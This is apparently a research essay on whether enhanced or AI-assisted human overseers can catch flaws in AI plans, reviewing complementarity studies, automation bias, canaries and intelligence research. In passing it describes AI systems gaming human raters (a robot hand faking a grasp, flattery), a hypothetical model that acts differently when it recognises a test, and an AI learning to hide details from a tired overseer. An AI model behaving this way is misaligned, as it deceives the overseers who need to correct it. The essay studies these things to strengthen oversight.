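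No one can yet upload a skill into someone's brain. Jiang argues that copying a pianist's brain activity into a beginner's would fail because the pattern is specific to the pianist's hands, muscles and years of practice. He leaves open whether an implant could someday write purely abstract knowledge, which is what an overseer would need. Even if it could, that would count as teaching the overseer rather than augmenting her.

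### A million connections

TsviBT doubts that connecting a brain to a computer would make the brain much better at solving problems, because programmers don't know how to write code that helps a brain think. He is more interested in connecting brain tissue to other brain tissue, since neurons can already organise themselves once linked. About half of the human brain is white matter, the long fibres that carry signals between distant regions, compared with about a tenth of a rodent's. He infers from this that fast long-range communication matters a good deal for intelligence. Wires could carry these signals faster than the fibres do, and in less space.

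He estimates that this would probably need more than a million connections to have a major effect, and the implants of 2024 had fewer than ten thousand. The number in use has not changed much. Harrell has 256 electrodes. According to McGill's personal newsletter, *2026 Annual Report*, Neuralink's current implant has 1,024, and the company is aiming for more than 3,000 in 2026, 10,000 in 2027 and 25,000 in 2028. Even the 2028 target is 2.5% of a million.

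Those counts also overstate how many connections work. Only 10–15% of the 1,024 electrodes (about 100–150) were working in Neuralink's first participant after some of the threads moved, and 39% (about 400) were working in its second.

More electrodes improve the decoding of movements, but with diminishing returns. Hahn and colleagues (2025) studied 14 implanted arrays and found that decoding quality rose with the logarithm of the number of electrodes, so each doubling added about the same amount. If the pattern held far beyond the range they studied, going from a thousand electrodes to a million would improve decoding about as much as going from one to a thousand. TsviBT's proposal might not follow this curve, because it would add communication inside the brain instead of reading out movements. But nobody has tested whether it would make anyone smarter, and his figure of a million is a guess.

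According to TsviBT, current electrodes kill more neurons than they record from, so implanting a million of them might damage the abilities they were supposed to improve. The electrodes also miss some of the signalling between neurons. Synapses send signals in both directions and regulate each other, which may be important for learning.

Linking two people's brains might require only about ten thousand connections, which Neuralink hopes to reach next year. TsviBT thinks this is worth trying, though he isn't sure it would make people much better at philosophical problems. Two linked overseers could share suspicions that neither could yet put into words. They might also share their mistakes, so an AI company that now gets two separate opinions on the successor plan could get two that are less independent.

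Researchers could also add capacity by growing brain tissue in a dish and wiring it to a person's brain, and in principle they could keep adding more. The best-known demonstration of such tissue doing useful work is DishBrain, a culture of neurons that learned to play a simple version of the video game Pong. The connection would still need electrodes, with all their problems, and TsviBT thinks the main additional obstacle would be growing tissue that could help a person think.

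### Has an implant made anyone reason better?

No published trial has shown that an implant improves reasoning or judgement in a healthy person. The nearest result comes from *Thalamic deep brain stimulation in traumatic brain injury* (Schiff et al., 2023), in which researchers implanted stimulators in six people who had struggled with attention and planning for years after a brain injury. The researchers withdrew one person for not following the protocol. The other five became between 15% and 52% faster at a test in which they connected numbers and letters in alternating order. This test requires mental control as well as speed, so it is closer to an overseer's work than moving a cursor is. But the stimulation partly restored an ability that injury had reduced, which is different from raising a healthy person's ability above normal.

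To test whether an implant helps people find mistakes, researchers might not need to operate on healthy people and expose them to the risk of bleeding and infection. Some people with spinal injuries already have implants for medical reasons, and many people with these injuries reason as well as anyone else. Researchers could give them arguments that contain hidden mistakes and see whether they find more of them with the implant switched on. There would be little point in doing this at present, because most of these implants only read from the motor cortex and do not affect the parts of the brain that would be looking for the mistakes.

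## Whether people helped by AI catch more of its mistakes

Researchers have tested whether AI assistants help people find mistakes, but nobody has tested whether brain implants do. In the largest test of AI assistants, people who had one did better on the questions the AI got right and worse on the questions it got wrong. For an overseer, the loss matters more than the gain, because the overseer's main job is to stop a plan when the AI is wrong about it.

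### Early work on critics and raters

In 2024, researchers at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model that looks for bugs in code written by other models. People who used it did better than people working alone, but Jain and colleagues note that they did no better than the model alone. Experiments with debate in 2022 and 2023 also gave mixed results. Debate mainly helped when the debaters knew something the judge didn't, such as the contents of a passage the judge hadn't read. The overseer of the successor plan can read the whole proposal but lacks an idea needed to judge it, so those gains may not carry over to her.

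Researchers also noticed early on that an AI system can learn to look successful without succeeding. In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by asking people which of two video clips looked better. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it only seemed to be holding the ball. Language models trained on human approval can similarly learn to tell people what they want to hear. Those early models are long out of date, but developers still train new ones on human judgements. If the people judging use AI assistants, it matters whether the assistants make these people easier or harder to fool.

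### Measuring what a person adds

The largest study so far is *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, published by Shi, Christ and colleagues in October 2026. They recruited 416 people online and asked them to judge 3,957 items, many of which resemble an overseer's work. For some items, participants judged whether a household robot should carry out or refuse a task, whether an AI system's message was deceptive, or whether an AI agent had behaved suspiciously. The rest covered reasoning, bias, factual and cultural knowledge, and which of two replies a user had preferred. Every item had a reference answer. The researchers chose tasks on which an AI model scored below 70%, because people can't correct a model that rarely errs.

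Three people judged each item unaided, and their most common answer counted as the human verdict. Another three saw three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, in random order and each with a short reason. A third group of three worked through subtasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it produced with high confidence, and left the rest blank. People could change any answer it had filled in.

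The researchers then compared the human verdicts with what the AI models answered on their own. Let *H* be 1 if the human verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *A* be the same for the model. They define

opportunity = P(*H* = 1, *A* = 0)

risk = P(*H* = 0, *A* = 1).

The opportunity is the share of items on which people could correct the model, and the risk is the share on which they would replace its right answer with a wrong one. Someone who always knew whether to believe the people or the model would be more accurate than the better of the two, by a margin equal to the smaller share.

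Unaided people were right on 62.5% of items and Sonnet on 65.3%, but they often failed on different items. On 12.7% of items only the people were right, and on 15.5% only Sonnet was. Someone who always chose the right answer when either had it would therefore have been right on 78.0%.

For an overseer, the most important measure is how often people are right when the model is wrong, or P(*H* = 1 | *A* = 0). Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of items, and unaided people were right on 36.7% of those.

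Help from AI barely changed people's overall accuracy, which was 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with subtasks, because gains on the items the models got right offset losses on the items they got wrong. On the items Sonnet got wrong, people who saw its candidate answers were right only 20.6% of the time, down from 36.7%. On the items Gemini got wrong, people who used its subtasks were right 21.8% of the time, down from 36.2%.

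| Right human verdicts per 1,000 items | Unaided | With that model's help |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right (653 items) | 498 | 546 |
| Sonnet wrong (347 items) | 127 | 71 |
| Gemini right (634 items) | 493 | 565 |
| Gemini wrong (366 items) | 132 | 80 |

People who saw Sonnet's answers therefore corrected about 44% fewer of its errors. In other words, shared failures were more common with the assistance.

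The household robot tasks come closest to approving or rejecting a plan. Unaided people wrongly approved 10.3% of the detailed, unsafe plans, compared with 18.8% for people given candidate answers and 15.1% for people given subtasks. The people with help also approved more of the safe plans. A company that measured only how often its overseers were right could easily miss that they had become more willing to approve plans, whether safe or unsafe.

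### How the help led people astray

Sonnet's list sometimes included the right answer even when Sonnet favoured a wrong one. People couldn't see which answer it favoured, yet among those who chose from the list in such cases, only 11% picked the right answer on the deception items and 16% on the items about which reply a user had preferred. They were presumably following the most persuasive of the explanations, all of which Sonnet had written.

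In one of the deception items, an AI system told a user that their demographic group was less likely to have eating disorders, which assumed the user was male. When the user then asked for a definite answer about their gender, the system said it had no information about it. All three unaided people called this deceptive. Sonnet favoured the answer that it was truthful, and two of the three people who saw Sonnet's list agreed.

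Subtasks were supposed to give people the parts of a question that the AI was unsure about. But on the cultural knowledge items, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions, so people mostly reviewed its answers instead of contributing their own.

Splitting a question into subtasks could also lead people to a wrong answer when the AI had the right one. One item asked for a Danish film director whose birth year was a certain number of years after those of two other people. Gemini's answer was correct, but the subtasks didn't show it. The three people who worked on the item each started from a different fact that Gemini had filled in, and each reached a different wrong answer.

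The overseer of the successor plan would face a similar danger if an assistant answered her list of smaller questions for her. If it confidently said that the successor could not recognise a test, the answers to the remaining questions would all seem to support approval.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, an earlier study by Yuzheng Xu and colleagues, found a different problem with subtasks. They raised people's accuracy on questions about long texts by 25 percentage points but made no difference on three sets of deception items. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which wrote the subtasks, had split up the subject of each conversation. If an AI system was giving gardening advice, people got subtasks about gardening and none about whether the system was behaving suspiciously. Shi and colleagues tried to fix this by making the model state the overall aim and explain how each subtask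 served it. That may have helped, but people still corrected fewer of Gemini's errors.

### Different people in each group

Shi and colleagues can't be sure that the assistance caused the drop. They collected the three sets of judgements in separate studies between 23 July and 22 August 2026, and have no record of assigning people to them at random. For the household robot tasks, 11 people made all the unaided judgements, about 175 each, while 21 people used candidate answers and 43 used subtasks. If several of those 11 were unusually careful, that could explain much of the difference on unsafe plans.

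The whole result is harder to explain this way. In an analysis of individual judgements that weighted all eight sets of items equally, accuracy on the items the model got wrong fell by 12.6 points with candidate answers and 10.8 with subtasks. But Sonnet supplied all the candidate answers and Gemini all the subtasks, so the difference could be due to the kind of help or to the model.

Wrong reference answers could also exaggerate the harm. The researchers required at least 90% of them to be right, so up to 10% could be wrong. When a reference answer is wrong and the AI is right, someone who follows the AI appears to have missed an error.

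The 800 items about users' preferences are especially doubtful, because people in the study couldn't see the earlier conversation. In one item, a user had preferred a reply that ended by asking about a movie they had watched. Both AI models flagged the question as out of place, and everyone who had their help thought so too, which was reasonable without the earlier conversation.

Some of the harm came from weak assistants. On 300 factual questions, candidate answers from a version of Sonnet that couldn't search the web lowered accuracy by 26.3 points. Some people may have trusted Sonnet instead of looking up the answer. A better assistant would probably have lowered accuracy less on those questions, although people might have trusted it more when it was wrong.

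### Showing evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues found a kind of help without this drawback. They had people judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unaided people was right 71.3% of the time.

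The researchers showed different groups different parts of the fact-checker's work on the sentences where its confidence was lower. They divided a single pool of people among the groups and tested them all at the same time, so the comparison is better than the one in Shi and colleagues' study. Seeing the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict made people do much better when the verdict was right and worse when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

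Another group saw only the search results and the quotations the fact-checker picked out. When the fact-checker was right, this group's accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the fact-checker was wrong, the group was right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for people without help, a difference that could be due to chance. A fact-checker that reaches the wrong verdict may still have found the right web page, and someone who sees only the page can draw a better conclusion from it.

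People who saw a short debate between two versions of the fact-checker did about as well as people with no help. The debate neither misled them when the fact-checker was wrong nor helped them when it was right.

When the researchers accepted the fact-checker's confident verdicts and gave the other 280 sentences to people with evidence, the combined accuracy was 91.3%. The people's majority vote was right on about 237 of those 280 sentences (84.5%), while the fact-checker alone was right on 169. People can use an AI system's own evidence to correct it, at least when someone knows which cases to send them.

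In a later round with the same pool of people, who had more practice by then, unaided accuracy on all the sentences was 82.7%. Seeing the evidence no longer made a measurable difference, and people who saw the fact-checker's full output, including its verdict and confidence, did worse than people without help. An expert overseer probably has more in common with these practised people than with the beginners, so a company can't assume that help designed for beginners will suit her.

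Yuzheng Xu and colleagues also focused on questions where the AI was unsure. GPT-5-mini showed people its two most likely answers with explanations, and their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on questions it got wrong, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. The help did no measurable harm on the questions the model got wrong, but there was little sign that it helped people correct the model.

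The successor plan is a difficult case for the evidence-only approach. Every result in the proposal is accurate, so an assistant that only collected evidence from it would show the overseer many good results. She would also need evidence from outside the proposal, such as examples of models that behaved differently when they recognised a test. An assistant could find those examples without giving a verdict, but it would have to think to look for them.

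### Choosing whom to believe

A company could avoid misleading its overseer by having her judge the plan before she sees the AI's assessment of it. It would then need a way to choose between the two verdicts when they differed.

Confidence was a useful guide in Jain and colleagues' study, where sending the sentences the fact-checker was least confident about to unaided people raised the combined accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. It worked much less well in other studies. In Yuzheng Xu and colleagues' study, the best rule scored 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone, and the study was far too small to detect a gain of that size. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, models and ways of measuring confidence. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the average was 0.3 points worse than relying on either the people or the model alone,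 whichever was better.

These rules fail when a model is confidently wrong. On 39 unsafe household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, while people had the right answer. The rule selected the answer from whichever side was more consistent, and the AI's answer in a tie, so it discarded all 39 corrections.

A company can give the overseer a veto, so that it approves a plan only when both she and the AI judge think it is safe. On the simpler household tasks, unaided people refused 48 unsafe tasks and 15 safe ones that Sonnet would have accepted. Requiring both to agree would have blocked all of these, which seems worthwhile when an unsafe plan could do serious harm. This rule would be less attractive for superhuman plans, since a careful overseer would veto nearly all of them.

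The study also gives a reason to pair an AI judge with a person rather than a second AI model. Sonnet's errors correlated at 0.60 with Gemini's, while human errors correlated at about 0.41 with AI errors. Someone who always picked the correct answer when either judge gave it would have scored 74.9% on the test items by choosing between the two models, and 78–79% by choosing between people and either model. On their own, people were less accurate than either model, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight sets of items.

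### Can AI models judge safety research?

Household tasks and factual sentences are very different from a proposal for training a new AI system. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer by testing whether AI models can tell which of two proposals for safety research is better. This matters for amplified oversight because an assistant that can't tell good research from bad can do little to help someone review it.

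Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before these discussions, they agreed about which proposal was better only an estimated 53% of the time. Afterwards, agreement rose to 68% on the judgements they felt strongly confident about. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, with an estimated agreement of 77%.

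Claude Fable 5 scored highest, agreeing with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, even though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the test can't reliably show which model judges best.

A low score doesn't prove that a model has bad judgement, because the test measures agreement with researchers who may be wrong. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Fable 5 scored higher, at 69%, on pairs of proposals that answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models pay too much attention to how well each one answers it.

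Training can improve this kind of agreement. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes models trained on scientists' ratings to predict which of two options a scientist would rate higher. The biology model was right 69% of the time for novelty and 62% for feasibility. Similar training on safety researchers' ratings might produce a more useful assistant. But the assistant would also learn to overlook what the researchers tend to overlook, so it would probably help least with a flaw that nobody has thought of yet.

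### How overseeing AI could wear down the overseer

All of these studies measured people over a few hours at most, apart from the later round of fact-checking, but an overseer might use an assistant every day for years. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that such long use would gradually weaken the abilities an overseer needs.

Their argument builds on what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. As a machine takes over more of a task, its operator gets less practice and loses track of what is going on. The machine then fails in a rare and difficult case, when the operator is least ready to take over. For someone overseeing AI, the successor plan could be that case, and she might have approved hundreds of ordinary, mostly sound proposals before it.

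Several tendencies would make this worse. Automation bias leads people to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Anchoring makes them more likely to agree with an answer they see before forming their own. People who must approve one step after another develop approval fatigue and stop reading closely. Mitchell and colleagues add that an AI agent can produce plans, reasoning and results faster than anyone can review them.

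The evidence that people lose skill is still fairly thin. Experienced programmers who oversee AI coding agents describe becoming distant from the code they have to review, and then struggling to find even simple problems. They tend to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. An overseer with the same habit would approve the successor plan, since the evidence for it is good test results. But taking shortcuts doesn't show that these programmers have lost the ability to review code, and they might still do well if they had to slow down.

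Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker connectivity between brain regions. This is roughly what we would expect while a machine does some of the work, and we can't tell from it whether those people would write worse essays without the model a year later.

Jain and colleagues' study of fact-checkers offers some evidence on the other side, suggesting that people can use an AI assistant without losing skill if they keep doing the checking themselves. Unaided accuracy rose between the first round and the last, even though people from the same pool had worked with AI help in between. Practice may not explain the whole rise, because better fact-checkers may have been more likely to come back. The risk of losing skill is probably greater when people only approve the assistant's work.

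Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines, which some critics expect. A search engine, they argue, gives people a document to evaluate, whereas people using an agent have to authorise actions in a long plan already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt quickly enough when the agents keep changing.

Lost skill could also affect the AI systems. Suppose a tired overseer starts to approve any plan with a fluent, confident summary. If the company trains its AI system on her approvals as successes, the system will learn to write such summaries and to leave out details that might make her stop and think, which would make careful review a little harder with each round of training.

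### Keeping overseers sharp

Mitchell and colleagues list many remedies, some for developers and some for the organisations that use AI agents. The simplest is to have the overseer record her own judgement before she sees the AI's. For the successor plan, she could write down the three most likely ways it could fail before opening the assistant's review. This would make her less likely to anchor on the assistant's answer and give the company a record of what she thought without it. The interface could also prompt her at important moments to say what evidence would change her mind.

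A company can also plant known errors, called canaries, in the AI's output to see whether the overseer catches them. If she starts to miss them, she may need a break, a different task or more training. Canaries measure attention fairly directly, but a clear answer requires many of them. Suppose an alert overseer catches 80% of planted errors and a tired one catches 50%. With ten canaries, the tired overseer would still catch seven or more about 17% of the time. Someone who reviews a few very large plans a year would rarely see enough canaries for a reliable test. The company can also plant only errors it understands, so canaries can't test whether she would notice a flaw that no one there can understand.

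Organisations can also look for signs of fatigue in how people work. If an overseer spends less and less time on each plan but approves as many as before, she may have stopped reading carefully. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that managers might use the data to judge her performance. If she knows the company is timing her, she could also leave a plan open while she does something else.

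Other measures protect overseers' skill in the long term. Overseers could regularly do the underlying work without AI, which for the successor plan would mean designing and running some training experiments themselves. They could take turns, so that nobody spends months only approving plans. The company could make sure that nobody benefits from a plan they approve, and could stop rewarding people for the number of plans they review.

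These measures take time, and people may not like them. Early evidence suggests that users prefer systems that let them rely on AI too much. Mitchell and colleagues drew their proposals from several fields and haven't tested them on people overseeing AI agents. Shi and colleagues' method would be a good starting point for testing them. Researchers could randomly assign people to answer before or after seeing the AI's answer, then compare how many of the AI's errors each group corrects.

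## Whether a smarter overseer judges better and keeps the same values

Enhancement is supposed to improve an overseer's judgement. This assumes that more intelligent people judge better, and that she would still care about the same things afterwards. Psychologists have often tested the first assumption, at least on people of fairly ordinary ability. The evidence on the second is mostly indirect, since nobody has yet made anyone much more intelligent.

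### Seeing one's own biases

Most people believe they are less biased than others, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. In 2012, Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich found that more intelligent people had larger blind spots. They described well-known biases, such as judging a decision by its outcome, and asked people how prone they and the average person were to each. People who reported higher scores on the SAT, a US university entrance test, saw a bigger difference between themselves and others. Yet they were generally no less biased when the researchers tested them, according to *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022).

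*The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that West and colleagues described the blind spot as an exception, because people of higher ability are less prone to most biases. The New Yorker's article about the study, "Why smart people are stupid", therefore overstates the finding. The exception is still worrying in an overseer, because someone who feels sure of her own objectivity has little reason to ask for a second opinion.

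People can misreport their SAT scores, so Mandel and colleagues gave them a short reasoning test instead. In two experiments, with 653 and 404 people, higher scores again went with larger blind spots, but the correlation was only 0.20 each time, so scores accounted for about 4% of the variation in blind spots. The larger blind spots seemed to arise because higher scorers rated themselves as less biased in the first experiment and rated other people as more biased in the second.

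The second experiment also tested people for six actual biases, by giving each person one of two versions of a question and comparing the answers. The two versions of the anchoring question, one meant to pull estimates down and the other up, produced average answers of about 190 and 845. More able people were less prone to anchoring, to judging decisions by their outcomes, and to accepting a bad argument because they believed its conclusion. Ability made no clear difference to the other three biases. One of those was the halo effect, in which one good quality improves someone's opinion of everything else. For example, elegant writing might make a flawed plan seem better.

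An able overseer who thinks she is less biased than most people may therefore be right about some biases. But people who felt especially immune to a bias were usually no less prone to it, so her confidence would be a poor guide to which ones she avoids. Mandel and colleagues suspect that much of the blind spot comes from how researchers ask about it. Participants first read that people in general show a bias, so they expect the average person to show it.

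### Reasoning towards a welcome conclusion

Intelligence might make some biases worse, since a clever person can find better arguments for what she already wants to believe. An overseer whose colleagues have spent a year on the successor, for example, may well want to believe it is safe. *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2013) tested this idea on 1,111 Americans, using a small table of numbers that is easy to misread.

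Some people were told that the table showed the results of a skin cream trial. Others were told that the same numbers showed the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns. To use figures from a later version of the test, suppose 32 rashes improved with the cream and 18 got worse, while 25 improved without it and 7 got worse. Then 64% of rashes improved with the cream, compared with 78% without it. People who compare only the numbers that improved, 32 and 25, may wrongly conclude that the cream works.

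People who were good with numbers were better at interpreting data about a skin cream. They were also better at interpreting data about gun control, but only when the right answer suited their politics, so the most numerate people were also the most divided. If the same were true of overseers, enhancement would help an overseer find flaws in plans she disliked but not in plans she hoped to approve.

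The result has not held up well. By 2023, one team had replicated it in Australia, six had failed to, and three had found mixed results. The original researchers suggested that small, unrepresentative samples could explain the failures. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) therefore tested a representative sample of 2,355 Americans on gun control and four other divisive topics. One of the original researchers had agreed beforehand that the sample was representative enough. More numerate people did better, by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, politics had a clear effect only on the less numerate half.

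Numeracy didn't remove the bias, however. Overall, people were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics, and this gap was no smaller among more numerate people. Suppose one person gets 50% of unwelcome answers right and 59% of welcome ones. A more numerate person might get 61% and 70% right, making fewer mistakes of both kinds but with the same 9-point gap.

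Stanovich and colleagues (2013) reviewed work on myside bias, the tendency to favour one's own side when weighing evidence, and concluded that its size has very little to do with intelligence. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* found that more numerate people were better at telling apart the results of two made-up climate studies, but could not establish whether numeracy reduced myside bias.

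Making the evidence easier to read may reduce this bias more than making the reader cleverer. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) gave people a similar table about whether Muslim prayer rooms affect support for extremism. Explaining how to do the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, while putting the percentages in the table reduced it substantially. Presumably people fall back on their politics when the work is tedious, but accept an answer they can see. An overseer could also benefit from a clear presentation of a plan, but she would have to trust whoever did the calculations.

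### Evidence from forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments are probably the best evidence that intelligence improves judgement. Participants put probabilities on future events, and the organisers later check what happened. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) describes a tournament in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 political events over two years.

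Organisers usually grade such forecasts with the Brier score, which in its simplest form is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability someone gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Someone who says 90% and is right 90% of the time averages 0.09. But if she is right only 70% of the time, her overconfidence raises her average to 0.25, no better than always saying 50%. If she had said 70%, she would have averaged 0.21. The score therefore rewards the calibration that Yudkowsky and Soares want from enhanced people.

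In a later account of this research, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues report that more accurate forecasters scored higher on several tests of intelligence, including abstract puzzles and questions with a tempting wrong answer, and knew more about politics. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) analysed two seasons of a tournament and also found that intelligence consistently predicted accuracy. Forecasters who had done well before tended to keep doing well, so luck alone can't explain the differences between them.

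Forecasting skill depends on more than intelligence. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test that accounts for 75% of the variation in forecasters' accuracy. Two of the skills that predicted accuracy, even among people of equal general intelligence, were paying attention to base rates (how often something happens in general) and revising a probability by the right amount in response to new evidence. Teaching can presumably improve both skills without brain enhancement.

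An overseer who judges the successor plan is also forecasting how the new model will behave. But she would have no useful base rate, because nobody has a long record of how often models this capable turn out to be safe after passing every test. The system that wrote the plan may also have chosen which evidence she sees, whereas political events don't select the evidence forecasters see. Good forecasters might handle these problems better than most people, but the tournaments weren't designed to test this.

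### From ordinary ability to seven SD

None of these studies included the kind of person TsviBT wants to create. A representative sample of 2,355 people should contain about three who are at least three SD above the mean in ability, and probably nobody above four SD. Predictions about people at seven SD are therefore guesses that go far beyond the data.

The simplest guess is that the relationship between ability and good judgement stays linear. If their correlation is *r*, someone seven SD above the mean in ability should, on average, be 7*r* SD above the mean in judgement. The predicted improvement in judgement is therefore modest unless the correlation is strong.

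| Correlation between ability and judgement | Average judgement of people at seven SD of ability | How rare that judgement is today |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.4 SD | 1 in 12 |
| 0.4 | 2.8 SD | 1 in 390 |
| 0.6 | 4.2 SD | 1 in 75,000 |
| 0.8 | 5.6 SD | 1 in 93 million |

Even at a correlation of 0.8, about 85 people alive today would judge as well as the average enhanced person. Enhanced people would still vary, so some would judge much better than their average. If the correlation were 0.6, roughly one in 250 of them should judge better than anyone now living. A company would then need to test enhanced people for judgement as well as intelligence before making any of them an overseer.

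Measured correlations between scores on IQ tests and bias tests are probably too low, partly because bias tests are often short and unreliable. *Overemphasized “g”* argues that researchers should show that these tests are reliable before treating rationality as separate from intelligence. If the true correlation were 0.5, the measured correlation between an IQ test with a reliability of 0.9 and a bias test with a reliability of 0.3 would be only 0.5 × √(0.9 × 0.3), or about 0.26.

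Another reason is that many participants are similar in ability. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* acknowledges that much of the research that found little connection between bias and intelligence used university students. The forecasters were also more intelligent than average. If a group's ability varies only half as much as the general population's, a true correlation of 0.4 shrinks to about 0.21. Correcting for both problems would move the estimate to a lower row of the table, where enhancement looks more useful.

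However, a correlation among existing people doesn't show what raising someone's intelligence would do. Intelligent people tend to stay in school longer and read more, which may explain some of their better judgement. The trend might also level off. Past some point, more ability might help people solve harder problems without making them any more honest about which ones they had solved. Yudkowsky and Soares hope instead that a step or two beyond Einstein would nearly eliminate overconfidence. Evidence from the ordinary range of intelligence neither supports that nor rules it out.

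A cheaper way to get some of the benefit, available now to any company that hasn't already done it, is to choose overseers with the one-hour forecasting test. The test accounts for 75% of the variation in accuracy, which is a correlation of about 0.87. The best of 1,000 ordinary candidates would be about 3.2 SD above average on the test, and so perhaps 2.8 SD above average in forecasting. If intelligence had a correlation of 0.4 with judgement, it would take seven SD of intelligence to give as much. The test may be less accurate for such high scorers, and the best candidate still couldn't judge a plan that is beyond every unaided person.

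### Starting from a decent mind

Better judgement would be dangerous in an overseer who no longer cared about the right things. One attraction of enhancing people is that they already have human motives. In Superintelligence (2014), Nick Bostrom discusses augmentation as a way to control a powerful mind, by which he means taking a mind whose motives are already acceptable and making it more intelligent. Engineers would then not have to design motives, as they would if they specified an AI system's goals directly, limited its ambitions to a narrow task, or gave it a procedure for working out what people would want.

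Engineers can't use augmentation on an AI system they build from scratch, but they could try it with a brain emulation, a biologically enhanced person, someone with a brain-computer interface, or even an organisation. Bostrom thinks the method looks better the less promising the alternatives seem. His main worry is that human motives might not survive a huge increase in intelligence, because they are complicated and evolved in a way nobody understands well. An AI system with a clean mathematical design would be much less like us, but its designers might be able to prove something about its behaviour.

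Bostrom was considering minds that end up superintelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a much smaller change, and they point out on the If Anyone Builds It site that the researchers they want to enhance wouldn't have to stay sane while growing into something millions of times larger. A smaller change should be less likely to damage a person's motives, though even a small shift in values could matter in an overseer.

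Suppose a plan would bring a benefit *b* if it is sound and do harm *h* if it is flawed. An overseer who weighs the two should approve the plan only if the chance of a flaw is below *b*/(*b* + *h*). If the harm is 99 times as large as the benefit, her limit is 1%. If enhancement leaves her reasoning intact but makes her care half as much about the harm, her limit rises to about 2%. She would still reject terrible plans and approve excellent ones, so her colleagues might work with her for years before they noticed any difference.

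### Why enhancement might change someone's values

In 2009, Yudkowsky sounded much more worried about this than he does now. He wrote that every part of the brain evolved to work with the other parts as they are, so improving one part changes the conditions that all the others depend on. One change might do no harm, but each additional change takes the brain further from the conditions it evolved for, and the sixth might cause a breakdown because the first five had used up the brain's tolerance.

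Yudkowsky's main example was Williams syndrome, which results from missing genes on chromosome 7. People with the syndrome are extremely sociable, and as children they lack the usual fear of strangers. They struggle with arithmetic and simple shape puzzles but speak fluently. Yudkowsky relied on the anthropologist Terrence Deacon's explanation that the back of the cortex is smaller than usual while the front is normal, so signals from the front, including some social emotions, dominate. If that is right, changing the relative size of two brain regions can change how someone feels about other people. An engineer who enlarged the front of the cortex to improve planning might change those feelings by accident.

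Yudkowsky also pointed out that someone whose goals changed a little at a time might not notice. One reader replied that everyone's goals change over the years and people are usually glad of it, since they judge the change by their new goals. For the same reason, an enhanced overseer's satisfaction is poor evidence that her values are intact. Another reader recalled an antidepressant that gave him more energy but also drew him into pointless arguments. He doubted that a less introspective person would have noticed the change.

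Yudkowsky's argument is strongest against inventing a new kind of brain, and weaker against combining genetic variants that healthy people already have. Biological systems are often robust, as a third reader objected, and people recover from some severe brain injuries. Intelligence also varies a great deal among healthy people, so some brains can be much more capable than others and still be healthy.

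The risk therefore depends on the method. TsviBT thinks brain emulation is the riskiest, partly because researchers would copy what they could of the brain and fill in the rest by trial and error. They could easily keep a guess that made the emulation better at reasoning, even if it also changed what the emulation cared about.

With genetic selection, a child has no earlier values to lose, but the variants that raise IQ might also affect personality. Suppose a genetic score for IQ has a correlation of −0.05 with kindness. The score would account for only 0.25% of the differences in kindness between people, a link so small that researchers might well ignore it. But if selection raised the score by ten SD, the average child would be half an SD less kind. Selecting for kindness at the same time could prevent this, provided someone had found the problem and could measure kindness well enough.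 TsviBT thinks parents could choose genomes that made a child unusually healthy and sane.

Adults who take a drug or receive gene edits already have values, so a change is easier to notice. Friends can compare the person before and after, and a drug's effects wear off. An AI assistant doesn't physically alter the overseer's brain, but years of its suggestions could still influence what she cares about, and the company that trained the assistant would have influenced those suggestions.

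### Intelligence without wisdom

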